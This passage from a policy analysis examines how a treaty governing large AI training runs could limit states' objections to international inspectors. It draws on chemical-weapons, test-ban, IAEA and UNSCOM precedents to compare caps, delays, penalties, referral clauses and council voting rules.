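| Completely opposed | 50% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
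| Opposed over first choice, same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed throughout | 26% | 19% | 7% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better than veto-rank in every pattern where improvement was possible, though the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. In the three patterns that were not completely opposed, the pair's combined earnings were only 2% to 3% higher with shortlisting. Under veto-rank, bad results in those three patterns were slightly more common among students who met the pattern later in their session, so practice did not help.

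In the experiment in the third row, the player who went first could offer a shortlist with their own favourite and two options that both players disliked, leaving out the compromise that both ranked second. Some opponents responded by choosing one of the disliked options, which cost both players money. They seldom did this when there was no compromise to leave out, so the first player's greed seems to have angered them. A state that felt cheated by a selection rule might similarly retaliate at its own expense, for example by holding up visas.

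Of these findings, the evidence for strategic objections probably applies best to inspectors, because it does not depend only on students and small sums. The economists also studied public-sector labour disputes in New Jersey between 1985 and 1996, in which unions and employers used veto-rank. They found 249 instances in which an employer had met the same two arbitrators in two separate cases, with no new experience of either in between. In about a third of them, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. Reversals this frequent suggest that many rankings were tactical, although some employers may have changed their minds. Other governments should therefore be slow to conclude from a state's objection that an inspector is unsuitable.

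The case for shortlisting itself is weaker. A union and an employer both need an arbitrator, and they often agree on who is incompetent. A government that is hiding a training run may want the least competent inspector it can get. That is closer to the completely opposed preferences in the first row, where the procedure cannot make both sides better off and can only spread the disappointment more evenly. Also, in the experiment two sides chose one person for one case. A treaty has to supply several teams for years, and other member states care about the choice but take no part in it.

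Treaties already use something like shortlisting, since the state removes names from the secretariat's list and the secretariat picks its teams from the rest. Unlike these treaties, the experiment fixed the length of the shortlist, as a numerical floor would. Even then, the first player's best strategy was to include one option they wanted and fill the other two places with the options their opponent liked least. A state could meet a floor in the same way, by accepting 60 people who can count chips and nobody who can interpret a log. This is another reason to set a separate floor for each skill.

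### Whether the allowance should renew

A cap is much weaker if the allowance renews every year and old objections stay in force. Under an overall cap of 12, a state could reject 12 of the 15 chip specialists in the first year and the other three in the second, with nine objections left over. Under a skill cap of three a year, it could reject all 15 by the fifth year. If the secretariat instead reset the skill cap each year to a fifth of the specialists still accepted, their number would fall more slowly, from 15 to 12, 10, 8 and then 7, but seven people can staff only three teams.

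An allowance that never renewed would be too strict, because a state might use up its objections long before a real spy appeared on the list. If 20 new inspectors joined each year, a state would consider 320 people over a decade and could reject 12 of them, fewer than one in 25.

The best option is probably to limit how many rejections a state can have in force at once. If the limit were three chip specialists, for example, a state that had reached it could reject a fourth only by accepting one of the first three, or after one of them left the job. This would let the state respond to new concerns without gradually rejecting every specialist. The state might abuse the rule by swapping names constantly, so that no specialist stayed long enough to learn its sites, but a limit of one swap a year in each specialty would prevent most of that.

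The Moscow Mechanism comes fairly close to this arrangement. Reservations are possible only when a state appoints or reappoints its experts, every three to six years, so in between everyone knows who can work where. An AI treaty might need more flexibility, because an inspector could take money from a competing company halfway through a term. But a state with evidence of misconduct could ask the secretariat to dismiss the inspector, and this need not count as an objection.

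### Whether states would use the full allowance

A cap might encourage objections that a state would not otherwise have made. A government that rejects 12 inspectors under today's rules has to explain itself, if only to the press. Under a cap of 12, it can answer that the treaty allows that number. Iran's ambassador made a similar argument in 2010, although no cap applied.

There is little evidence on whether states would treat a cap on objections as a quota. The laboratory experiment did not test this, because veto-rank required every player to use both strikes. The Moscow Mechanism has had a cap for decades, yet Benedek mentions no state that used even one reservation. That is mildly reassuring, but a state that can refuse to admit a mission altogether has less reason to object to its members. Drafters worried about this could make each further objection more burdensome than the last.

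Drafters should in any case choose a cap that lets the inspectorate keep working even if every state uses its full allowance. The formula above assumes full use, so a state that treats its allowance as a quota does no more harm than the drafters planned for. However, the secretariat then has to employ spare specialists. To be sure of having 12 available in every country when each state may reject a fifth, it needs 15. To be sure of 12 at data centres where two governments have separate allowances as well, it needs 20. Hiring those extra five could be the hardest part, because so few people qualify.

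## Making objections slower and more costly

A treaty can let states reject inspectors but make rejection less useful by delaying it, or discourage it with a penalty. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty banning nuclear tests both delay objections. Neither penalizes them, though the test-ban treaty does set penalties for abusing a different right.

### Timing rules

Under Part II, paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a state may object to a designated inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only 30 days after the secretariat receives it. Paragraph 5 bars a state from removing members of an inspection team once it has been notified of the inspection. The state learns who is on the team from that same notice, so it cannot use the information to remove them.

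The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. Paragraphs 22 and 23 of its Protocol contain almost the same rules (CTBTO, 2023). According to the American government's analysis of the treaty, reproduced in FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, paragraph 23 is meant to stop a state that is about to be inspected from using objections to delay or prevent the inspection.

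Under the CTBT, the director-general tells a state within six hours that another state has asked to have it inspected, but may leave the formal notice until 24 hours before the team arrives. Paragraph 23 does not apply until that notice is given. The 30-day delay before an objection takes effect covers the gap, because the team must arrive within six days of the request. If the state objected to an inspector on the first day, the inspector would already have been in the country for more than three weeks by the time the objection took effect.

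A test-ban inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension, so an objection made on the first day could still end an inspector's designation partway through. Paragraph 23 does not clearly prevent this, because the state objected before it received the notice. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by letting inspectors finish any inspection they have started.

Neither rule helps with inspectors the state has never accepted. Under both treaties, a state has 30 days to turn down a newly proposed inspector, who is then never designated there. The rules also don't help much against a government that plans ahead, since it can object a month before it starts a forbidden training run. Iran was not trying to disrupt one particular visit when it removed the enrichment specialists in 2023, and a 30-day delay would have given the IAEA at most another month of their work.

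A six-month delay would give the secretariat more time to find a replacement, but a state with good reason to suspect an inspector of spying would have to accept that person for longer. The secretariat could reduce the risk by assigning the inspector elsewhere in the meantime. The CTBT also lets the inspected state protect confidential information unrelated to the inspection, whoever is on the team.

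### Reasons and publicity

Under both treaties, a state "may include the reason" for an objection but does not have to. Requiring a reason would change little if any reason were accepted. Iran explained its objections in 2010 and 2023, and doing so did it no harm. The requirement could even be harder on honest governments. A government that has learned from an informer that an inspector is a spy may be unable to give that reason without exposing the informer, while a government that wants to get rid of a good inspector can give any reason it likes.

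START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, went further by limiting the grounds for objecting. In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a state could object to an inspector only if it had expelled the person, or if the person had a criminal conviction or was under indictment on its territory. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, applied the same grounds to removing an inspector the state had already accepted, and added violations of the inspection rules. The annex published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative required the state to establish the facts before removing the inspector.

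Other governments can check grounds like these. A state could still manufacture one by expelling or indicting an inspector, but that would attract more attention than a letter to the secretariat. START I also let each side reject any aircrew member or monitor it found unacceptable. Monitors watched a site continuously, so the two governments kept more discretion over people who would be staying than over short-term visitors. States might demand similar discretion under an AI treaty that stationed inspectors at data centres all year.

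An AI treaty's list of grounds for objecting to an inspector would need to include commercial conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a competitor or having recently worked for one. These conflicts are easy to document, but "recently" would have to mean within the last year or two, because a ten-year rule would disqualify many of the people who understand frontier training.

A treaty could impose a milder burden on objecting states by making their objections public. When an inspector loses designation under the CTBT, the secretariat has to tell only the state that objected and the state that nominated the inspector. But the CTBT and the Chemical Weapons Convention already require a similar refusal to be recorded. Under the CTBT, and under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention for challenge inspections, a state that requests an inspection may ask to send an observer, and the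 inspection report has to mention it if the inspected state refuses. The CTBT's reports go to every member state.

An AI treaty could make objections to inspectors public, preferably as counts by skill and nationality, because naming the inspectors could damage the reputations of people who had done nothing wrong. Country B's six objections would look less like ordinary caution if other governments could see that all six concerned people who read training logs. But publicity does not always deter objections. Two heads of the IAEA complained publicly about Iran's objections, and Iran did not back down.

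### Penalties and compliance findings

The CTBT comes closest to charging states for objections with its penalties for abusive inspection requests. Under Article IV, paragraph 67, if the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the secretariat's preparations. It can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council. States have a right to request inspections, just as they have a right to object to inspectors, so the negotiators accepted that a state might have to pay for abusing a right of this kind. The treaty is not in force, so no state has had to pay.

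Article V has a broader penalty. If a state fails to correct a compliance problem by a deadline, the conference of member states can suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty. It is doubtful whether a series of lawful objections would count as a compliance problem, so an AI treaty meant to penalize them this way should state explicitly that they do.

Objecting to inspectors could also lead to a less favourable compliance finding. Chemical inspectors must already report how well a state cooperated, and if the director-general cannot resolve remaining doubts, he must inform the governing body. An AI treaty could also require the secretariat to list the checks it could not make because the state had rejected the people qualified to make them. In Country B's case, the secretariat would then confirm the number of chips but report no conclusion on whether the logs were genuine.

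The more a state's objections weakened an inspection, the more its report would suffer. A state that rejected six of 100 inspectors who count chips would probably get the same report as before, while Country B would lose the most valuable part of its report. The secretariat should not declare a state non-compliant merely for objecting, because that would give other governments less reason to trust the secretariat's findings. However, the rule would not deter a government that does not care about a clean report.

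### Who stops objecting when the price rises

Extra inspection days are only a possible design, but they make it easy to see how a penalty affects a state's decisions. Let *p* be the number of extra days a state must accept if it objects to an inspector, and *b* the most it would accept to exclude that inspector. The state objects if *b* is greater than *p*.

Suppose Country F vaguely suspects that an inspector is passing secrets to a rival, and would accept up to four extra days of inspection to exclude them. Country G is hiding a training run and would accept up to 200 extra days to exclude an inspector who could expose it. If every objection added five days of inspection, Country F would be deterred but Country G would not. Deterring Country G would take more than 200 days, which would also deter nearly every honest objection. A flat penalty therefore mainly deters objections that the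 state doesn't care much about. Some of these will be petty, such as rejecting an inspector to annoy their government, but many will be reasonable precautions.

The number of extra inspection days a state owes can rise with each objection. This is meant to spare honest states, on the assumption that they will usually have doubts about only a few people. In one possible schedule, the first two objections add no days, the third adds one, the fourth adds two, and so on up to ten for the twelfth. A state that makes all 12 objections owes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 days. The table compares this schedule with a flat five days per objection.

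| Number of objections | Total days, flat price | Total days, rising price | Days for the last objection, rising price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 60 | 55 | 10 |

Country F could now reject two suspects without penalty. If it suspected more people and valued each exclusion at four days, it would stop after five objections, because the penalty for the sixth would equal the value of the exclusion.

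However, Country B could exclude all six of its log readers for a total penalty of 10 days, a third of the total under a flat penalty. Drafters could make the penalty rise more steeply for scarce skills, but Country G would then face a penalty of up to 200 days for excluding one person. A cap on objections within each skill would protect specialists better, and a rising penalty could then discourage states from using their full allowance.

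### Extra days without the specialists

The inspectorate may also be unable to carry out the extra days. Country A's 80 visits a year, at five working days each, require 400 days of inspection. If the 15 chip specialists worked in teams of two, only in Country A, and each spent 100 days a year in the field, they could staff 750 days of inspection. If Country A rejects 12 of them, the other three can staff 150. The penalty raises what Country A owes to 455 days, and the inspectorate can carry out only about a third of them.

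The secretariat could send teams without specialists, but their visits would be much less useful. In an invented example, a full team has a 2% chance each day of noticing a doctored log, and a team without specialists has a 0.1% chance. If each day is independent, the full team has an 87% chance of noticing the log over 100 days, and the other team has about a 10% chance. Adding the 55 penalty days raises the weaker team's chance to only 14%. It would need about 2,000 days to reach the full team's 87%.

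Penalty days make more sense when the remaining inspectors have the same skills as the rejected ones. Even then, the inspectorate bears much of the burden. For a team of five, 55 days amount to 275 working days, almost as much time as three inspectors spend in the field in a year. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties also require the organisation to reimburse the host for expenses such as meals and transport.

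It might be better to charge the state for recruiting and training a replacement. Iraq is a loose precedent. After the Gulf War it paid for its own inspections out of oil sales, as Kelley describes, though as a defeated country it had little choice. The charge would not deter a government that was hiding a large training run, but it would help the inspectorate replace the inspector it lost.

### Refunds for good reasons

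A treaty could protect honest objections by refunding the price when the objecting state gives a reason and the governing body, or whoever judges the matter, upholds it. If the chance that the reason is upheld is *r*, the expected price falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*). With an 80% chance, Country F's expected price would be one day instead of five, so it would object. With a 20% chance, Country G's expected price would be four days, and it would object too.

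Refunds would also allow a higher charge. Country F would tolerate any charge below 20 days, because it would expect to bear only a fifth of it. At 20 days, Country G would expect to bear 16, far less than the 200 it would accept. Refunds therefore help honest states like Country F but do little to stop determined cheats like Country G.

They may not even do that much for AI. Country G could point out that the inspector used to work for a competitor, which would often be true and sound convincing, while Country F might have only secret intelligence it could not show anyone. The dishonest state would then be more likely to get its days back. Since an inspection can't be undone, the treaty would also have to either delay the extra days until a ruling or deduct them from the next year's visits.

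### The dispute over American inspectors in Iraq, 1997

The UN Security Council once punished a state for refusing inspectors, though that state had no right to refuse them. After the Gulf War, the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Kelley writes that Iraq had no control over the inspectors' nationality.

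On 23 October 1997, the Council threatened to ban foreign travel by Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections. Six days later Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, announced that Iraq would cooperate only if no Americans took part. Six of the roughly 40 inspectors in the country were reportedly American, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Collapse of Iraq-UNSCOM Relations* (1997). From 3 to 7 November, Iraq kept inspectors out of sites because of their nationality. It also moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and the commission's cameras appeared to have been covered or tampered with (United Nations, 1997). Blocking a few inspectors had given Iraq time to interfere with the wider monitoring effort.

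The Council unanimously imposed the travel ban on 12 November in *Security Council resolution 1137 (1997) on the situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (UN Security Council, 1997). States had to refuse entry to the officials responsible, unless they were on genuine diplomatic assignments. The ban would end one day after Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, reported that Iraq was allowing unrestricted access to sites, records and people.

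RFE/RL (1997) reported that day that Iraq had already said it would not comply. On 13 November Iraq ordered the Americans to leave at once. Butler withdrew the other inspectors too, leaving a skeleton staff to look after the premises (Butler (1997), in *Letter dated 13 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*). He said that staying on without the Americans "would simply have completed Saddam Hussein's policy for him".

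Aziz argued that UNSCOM could work "with or without Americans", and about 34 other inspectors would have remained if the Americans had left. But excluding a nationality can also deprive an inspection team of expertise, as it later did in Iran. Several of the centrifuge experts who investigated Iraq's secret programme were American, according to Kelley.

On 20 November, after talks with Russia, Iraq agreed to let the full staff return. They arrived the next day and resumed inspections on 22 November, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

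The travel ban probably had little to do with this. The threat of a ban had not stopped Iraq from excluding the Americans, and Iraq expelled them the day after the Council imposed the ban. IPS's *Security Council to Move on Travel Ban* (1997) had predicted that the ban would seem mild. Meanwhile, the United States and Britain were reinforcing their troops in the Gulf, and Russia was trying to prevent an attack. Either could have mattered more to Iraq than the ban. The ban was also poorly designed to reverse the expulsion, because to end it Iraq would have had to open every site as well as readmit the six Americans.

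Butler's withdrawal of the whole team may have put more pressure on Iraq, which needed UNSCOM to certify its disarmament before the Council would lift economic sanctions. An AI inspectorate could also refuse to work with an incomplete team, but this would put pressure on the state only if it needed something from the inspectors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, larger training runs need the inspectors' written approval. If a state needed no approval, withdrawing the team would only leave that state unwatched. UNSCOM's inspectors were away from Iraq for a week, and the commission's members later asked Butler to assess how far the interruption had set back their work.

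Iraq may also have gained something from the dispute. It had complained that Americans dominated UNSCOM, and Aziz claimed that they made up almost a third of its staff, although Butler put the figure at 14%. On the day the inspectors returned, UNSCOM's members recommended asking governments for more experts to "broaden the multinational nature of inspection teams" (Butler (1997), in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*). The Security Council endorsed their recommendations on 3 December.

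The settlement broke down on 13 January 1998, less than eight weeks after the inspectors returned. Iraq stopped cooperating with another team, complaining that the team had too many American and British members. UNSCOM had the Security Council's legal backing and an explicit right to choose its own inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have much less support in a dispute with the United States or China, since either could veto any penalty the Council proposed.

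## Sending repeated objections to a governing body

Referring repeated objections to the treaty's governing body lets it hear the state's reasons and decide whether the state has gone too far, whereas a cap or penalty depends only on the number of objections. Nuclear inspection rules have provided for referral since 1961, and the chemical and test-ban treaties later adopted similar clauses. But under all of them, one official decides whether the governing body considers the problem, and none specifies what the body can do about it.

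### The wording of four referral clauses

The oldest clause appears in the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a set of rules for guiding the negotiation of inspection agreements. If a state objects to an inspector, the director-general proposes someone else. If the state keeps refusing, he "may refer" the matter to the Board of Governors "if, in his opinion, this refusal would impede the inspections". He therefore judges whether the refusals would impede inspections, and even if he thinks they would, he doesn't have to refer the matter.

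The IAEA's 1972 model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, drops both "may" and "in his opinion". Under paragraph 9, as reproduced by FAS, repeated refusals that would impede inspections "would be considered by the Board upon referral by the Director General". The Board apparently has to consider refusals once the Director General refers them, but the paragraph does not specify when he must refer them, so he keeps his discretion.

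Part II, paragraph 7 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex is stricter. The director-general "shall refer the issue to the Executive Council" if refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the secretariat's work. The refusals need not be repeated, so rejecting one important person could be enough. However, the duty arises only if the refusals have this effect "in the opinion of the Director-General". A director-general who wanted to avoid a quarrel could conclude that enough inspectors remained, and it would be hard to prove that he had broken the rule.

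Paragraph 24 of the CTBT's Protocol, as published by the CTBTO, is nearly identical, but refers to the purposes of an inspection instead of the secretariat's tasks. The American government's analysis, reproduced by FAS, calls this a mechanism for dealing with abuse of the right to reject inspectors. It also says that the sentence "allows" the director-general to refer a problem, although the treaty says "shall". "Allows" is a fair description, because the duty depends on the director-general's own opinion.

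| Clause | What the refusals must do | Director-general's role | What the governing body may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA rules, 1961 | Impede inspections, in his opinion, after repeated refusals | May refer | "Appropriate action" |
| INFCIRC/153, 1972 | Impede inspections, after repeated refusals | Refers, but no duty stated | "Appropriate action" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Leave too few inspectors or hamper the secretariat, in his opinion | Must refer | Not stated |
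| CTBT, 1996 | Leave too few inspectors or hamper an inspection's purposes, in his opinion | Must refer | Not stated |

The chemical and test-ban clauses may also have a gap. They cover the "non-acceptance" of "proposed" inspectors. Both treaties use these terms for refusing a newly proposed inspector, and "objection" for removing one the state has already accepted. Read literally, the clauses would not cover removals like Iran's in 2023. Under the chemical convention, a director-general could probably still report such removals to the council, because Article VIII, paragraph 40, in the OPCW's text, requires the secretariat to tell the council about any problem in carrying out its functions. An AI treaty could avoid the gap by explicitly covering both refusals and removals.

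A director-general who hopes for a second term has a reason to be cautious about referring a powerful state, because he or she may need the votes of that state and its allies. Under the chemical convention, the conference of member states appoints the director-general for four years, on the council's recommendation, and may renew the appointment once. The CTBT has the same arrangement, according to FAS.

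### A trigger based on numbers

A count of rejected inspectors could replace the official's opinion as the trigger for referral. A clause in an AI treaty might read:

> If a state objects to an inspector, and its objections in force then exclude at least two people and more than one fifth of all inspectors in any listed skill, the secretariat shall refer the matter to the governing body within two days.

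In the earlier example of 15 chip specialists, a state could reject three without consequences, because three is exactly one fifth. Rejecting a fourth would send the matter to the governing body. Country B had six log readers to choose from, so its second rejection would have triggered a referral. The minimum of two people prevents a single objection from doing so in a group of four or fewer.

The total has to include the inspectors whom the state has already rejected. Otherwise the state could shrink the group a little at a time, as it could under a cap that renewed every year. The clause applies only when a state makes a new objection. If two accepted specialists resigned, the state's three rejections would make up 23% of the remaining 13, but it would be unfair to refer the state because other people had resigned.

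A cap on objections within each skill would forbid the fourth rejection, whereas this trigger allows it but makes the state defend it. A treaty could use both, referring objections to the governing body once they exceed one fifth of the inspectors with a given skill and capping them at one third. A state could then reject three of the 15 chip specialists freely. The fourth and fifth rejections would go to the governing body, and a sixth would be invalid.

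The trigger still involves some judgement, because the secretariat has to decide who counts as a chip specialist. But it would decide this in advance and for every state at once, which would make favouring a particular government harder. Like a cap, the count would miss informal pressure of the kind Iraq may have used, so the treaty would have to require the secretariat to propose every qualified inspector to every state.

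Some referrals would be pointless. A country with one small data centre could reject four of the 15 chip specialists and still leave 11, far more than an inspection there would need. The CTBT has a model for dropping such cases. Once the council has let an inspection continue past its early phase, the inspection team may recommend ending it. Under Article IV, paragraph 50, the recommendation takes effect unless two thirds of the council vote against it within 72 hours. A director-general could recommend dropping a harmless referral under the same rule. The director-general would still exercise judgement, but only after all the members had learned of the objections.

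### Deadlines and what the inspector does meanwhile

None of the four clauses sets a deadline for the governing body or lets the rejected inspector work while members discuss the matter, so delay helps the objecting state. The IAEA's Board took almost nine months to call on Iran to reinstate the specialists it had removed in 2023. A developer could start and finish a large training run in that time.

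Both treaties require much faster decisions on whether to inspect. The chemical council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and its discussions may not delay the inspectors. The test-ban council has 96 hours to decide on a request. FAS's *Article IV*, another part of the American analysis, explains that some negotiators wanted a formal round of consultation and technical evaluation before the council voted. Others feared that short-lived evidence of an explosion would disappear during the delay. They compromised by running the consultation alongside the council's work.

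The state facing inspection has 72 hours to explain itself. If it delays, the council may approve an inspection that a prompt answer would have made unnecessary. The same incentive would work for objections. A state could have a week to give its reasons, and the governing body would vote on schedule whether or not the state had given them.

Resolving a dispute over an inspector can take longer than 96 hours, because someone may need to check the person's shareholdings or past employers. Under the chemical and test-ban treaties, a state's objection to an inspector it has already accepted takes effect only after 30 days. If the governing body had to decide within 21 days, the inspector could keep working until then, and the state would have to tolerate the person for no longer than it already does under those treaties.

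Newly proposed inspectors are harder to deal with, because admitting one immediately would leave the state no protection against a spy. It would be safer to keep the new inspector out until the governing body decides. The inspectorate would lose up to three weeks of work from someone who does not yet know the state's sites, but this small loss is worth accepting to keep the state's confidence in the procedure.

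### What the governing body can order

The referral clauses contain little about remedies, so a governing body has to rely on its general powers. Under INFCIRC/153, as published by FAS, the IAEA's Board can call on a state to take action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while a separate dispute-settlement procedure is under way. The Board may also report a state if it finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. It does not have to prove that any material is missing, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

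In principle, the Board could report a state whose lawful objections had made verification impossible. But losing a few specialists would seldom make it impossible. After Iran removed the IAEA's enrichment specialists, the agency could still measure uranium and count centrifuges.

The chemical convention addresses the abuse of rights more directly. Article VIII, paragraph 36 of the OPCW's text covers "abuse of the rights provided for under this Convention", which could include the right to object to inspectors. The council can ask a state to correct the problem by a certain date. If it thinks more is needed, it can inform all the members or take the matter to their conference with recommendations. In grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

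None of these powers clearly allows a council to admit a rejected inspector. INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to obtain the state's consent, and the chemical annex bars anyone a state has not accepted from taking part in inspections there. An AI treaty should therefore state that the governing body can cancel an objection. The state might still refuse to let the inspector in, but that refusal would then violate the treaty.

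The governing body could rule on how many inspectors a state must accept instead of ruling on each one. If Country B had rejected all six log readers, the governing body could order it to accept four of its choice. Country B could then exclude the two it distrusted most without revealing secret intelligence about them. It might exclude the two best readers instead, but the inspectorate would still have four people who could recognise a doctored log.

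Arbitrators may be better than a council of governments at judging disputes about facts, such as whether an inspector owns shares in a competitor. INFCIRC/153 already allows either side to take most unresolved disputes about an agreement to three arbitrators, whose decisions are binding. The state and the agency each choose one, and those two choose the chairman. If one side has not chosen within 30 days, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose for it, so neither side can block the tribunal by doing nothing. The two arbitrators then have another 30 days to agree on a chairman before either side can ask the President to choose one. Assembling the tribunal could take two months or more, so it is better suited to appeals than to the initial decision.

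### What happens if the governing body does not decide

A divided council may not reach a decision, so the treaty's default rule can settle the dispute. The chemical and test-ban treaties have opposite defaults on whether an inspection should go ahead.

Under Article IX, paragraph 17 of the OPCW's text of the convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of all council members vote to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and any 11 members can ensure it goes ahead by voting against stopping it, abstaining or staying away. The requesting state and the state to be inspected take no part in the decision. If both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote, and nine would be enough to ensure the inspection goes ahead, assuming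 that the three quarters is still calculated from 41.

Article IV, paragraph 46 of the CTBT, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires at least 30 of the council's 51 members to approve an inspection before it can begin. If fewer approve, preparations stop, so any 22 members can block an inspection without voting against it.

Negotiators argued for a long time over the council's role in inspections, according to FAS. Some wanted a "red-light" system, in which inspections would go ahead unless the council stopped them, as under the chemical convention. Supporters of a "green-light" system wanted the council to approve each inspection, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators settled on 30 votes, between a simple majority (26) and a two-thirds majority (34).

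The treaty reverses the default once an inspection is under way. The team must send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to stop it. The table compares these rules with the ones that would apply to a referred objection.

| Question before the council | Result if it takes no decision | Votes needed to change that | Members who can prevent the change |
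|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a chemical challenge inspection | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 | 11 |
| Begin a test-ban inspection | No inspection | 30 of 51 | 22 |
| Stop a test-ban inspection after the progress report | Inspection continues | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Extend a test-ban inspection beyond 60 days | No extension | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Act on a referred objection, chemical convention | Objection stands | 28 of 41 | 14 |
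| Act on a referred objection, CTBT | Objection stands | 34 of 51 | 18 |

The last two rows follow from the councils' ordinary rule that substantive decisions need two thirds of all members, because neither treaty sets a special majority for referred objections. As a result, the chemical convention makes it very difficult to stop a challenge inspection but fairly easy to protect a state's objections to the inspectors who would carry it out.

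The two defaults for inspections would produce very different results if a treaty applied them to objections. Suppose a state has rejected all six log readers. About half of the council wants to admit them, a quarter supports the state, and the rest abstain. On a council of 41, that could mean 21 members for admission, 10 against and 10 abstaining. Under a rule modelled on chemical challenge inspections, the objection would lapse unless 31 members upheld it, so the log readers could go in. On a council of 51, the split might be 26 for admission, 13 against and 12 abstaining. Under a rule modelled on the CTBT, admission would need 30 votes, so it would fail by four.

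An abstention has the same effect as a vote against under these rules, because they count all members, not just those who vote. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 23 of its 35 members voted in favour. If the resolution had needed two thirds of all members, or 24 votes, it would have failed, although only three governments opposed it.

A bloc of states could exploit a default that favours the inspectorate. If any 11 of 41 members could defeat an objection, the ten Western states on the chemical council would need only one ally to force an inspector on a country that believed the person was a spy. China and Russia would be unlikely to accept that. The test-ban rule is harder for a bloc to exploit, because blocking an inspection takes 22 members and no two of the six regional groups on the test-ban council hold more than 20 seats together.

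A better rule would probably let an objection lapse unless a simple majority of all members upheld it, which would mean 21 votes on a council of 41. A bloc of 11 could not then overrule the rest. But a state with good evidence would have to persuade half the members, and it might be unable to show them intelligence from a secret source. This is less of a problem if the rule applies only above the numerical trigger. A state could then reject its first three chip specialists without persuading anyone, and would need the council's support only to reject the fourth and fifth.

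### Whether a council would confront a powerful member

The governments that sit on these councils have many reasons to avoid offending a powerful state. The IAEA's slow response to Iran's removals suggests that a council may hesitate even when the state is not a great power. The United States and China could put far more pressure on other members than Iran could.

Powerful states are also likely to sit on the governing body themselves. The American analysis of the CTBT, reproduced by FAS, expresses confidence that the United States would serve on its council continuously. The chemical convention normally reserves 16 of its council's 41 seats for the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. If an AI treaty used the same formula for the AI industry, those 16 seats would go to the states with the most to inspect. Only 14 members are needed to block action on an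 objection under the ordinary two-thirds rule.

A council of only the United States and China, acting by consensus, would be even less useful. Because either could block a decision, each country could keep its own objections in place if objections stood by default, or force any inspector on the other if they lapsed by default.

An AI treaty should at least prevent the objecting state from voting on its own case. The chemical convention excludes the requesting and inspected states from a decision to stop a challenge inspection, but it has no such exclusion when an objection to an inspector is referred to its governing body. The CTBT lets the requesting and inspected states take part in discussions about an inspection "without voting". That wording would not clearly cover a dispute over inspectors that arose before anyone had requested an inspection.

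Automatic triggers partly address the problem of powerful members, because no government has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in 2026, argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections of a violator protected by a great power. They propose a global monitoring network that would combine data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing with information volunteered by operators. A sufficiently unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection.

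The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not discuss particular cases in which a patron deterred a request, and a government might also hold back to protect its intelligence sources. A later post from the same centre, Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), includes automatic inspection among the features that affect whether a treaty can deter cheating. However, it uses data from 31 arms control agreements to examine whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification, not whether automatic inspections deter more cheating than requested ones.

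*Article X* of the draft AI treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make challenge inspections partly automatic. The treaty organisation's own analysis could prompt an inspection without a request from any state, but a majority of the council would have to approve it. Like the draft by Scher and colleagues, the article also requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, so a state outvoted on the inspection could still delay it by rejecting the inspectors. The article does not specify who would give the requesting state's approval if no state had made a request.

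A treaty could use both automatic inspection and automatic referral, provided it settled disputes over inspectors before an emergency arose. Automatic inspection alone would not resolve a state's earlier objections to inspectors. If Country B's electricity use suddenly jumped, a team might arrive within days but include nobody who could read the logs. Automatic referral would alert the council to the missing log readers, though it would not send a team.

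An automatic referral would also rest on firmer evidence than an inspection triggered by a jump in electricity use. The secretariat would have a written notice of every objection, so the state could hardly dispute the count. Such a jump in electricity use, however, could come from a forbidden training run, a new customer or a heatwave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that designers still have to work out how to calibrate inspection triggers.

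A powerful state's allies on the council can still protect it after a referral. Under the existing treaties they can do so by abstaining, because an objection stands unless two thirds of the members act against it. If an objection instead lapsed unless a majority supported it, those allies would have to vote openly to keep the inspectors out. Some would do that for the United States or China, but fewer might for a state like Iran.

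## Standing rosters of pre-approved inspectors

A roster is a standing list of inspectors whom states have approved in advance, and from which the secretariat later draws its teams. Disputes over inspectors are easier to settle while the list is being drawn up, because a state's objection can't delay an inspection and the governing body has weeks to check the facts. The state also doesn't yet know who will visit which site.

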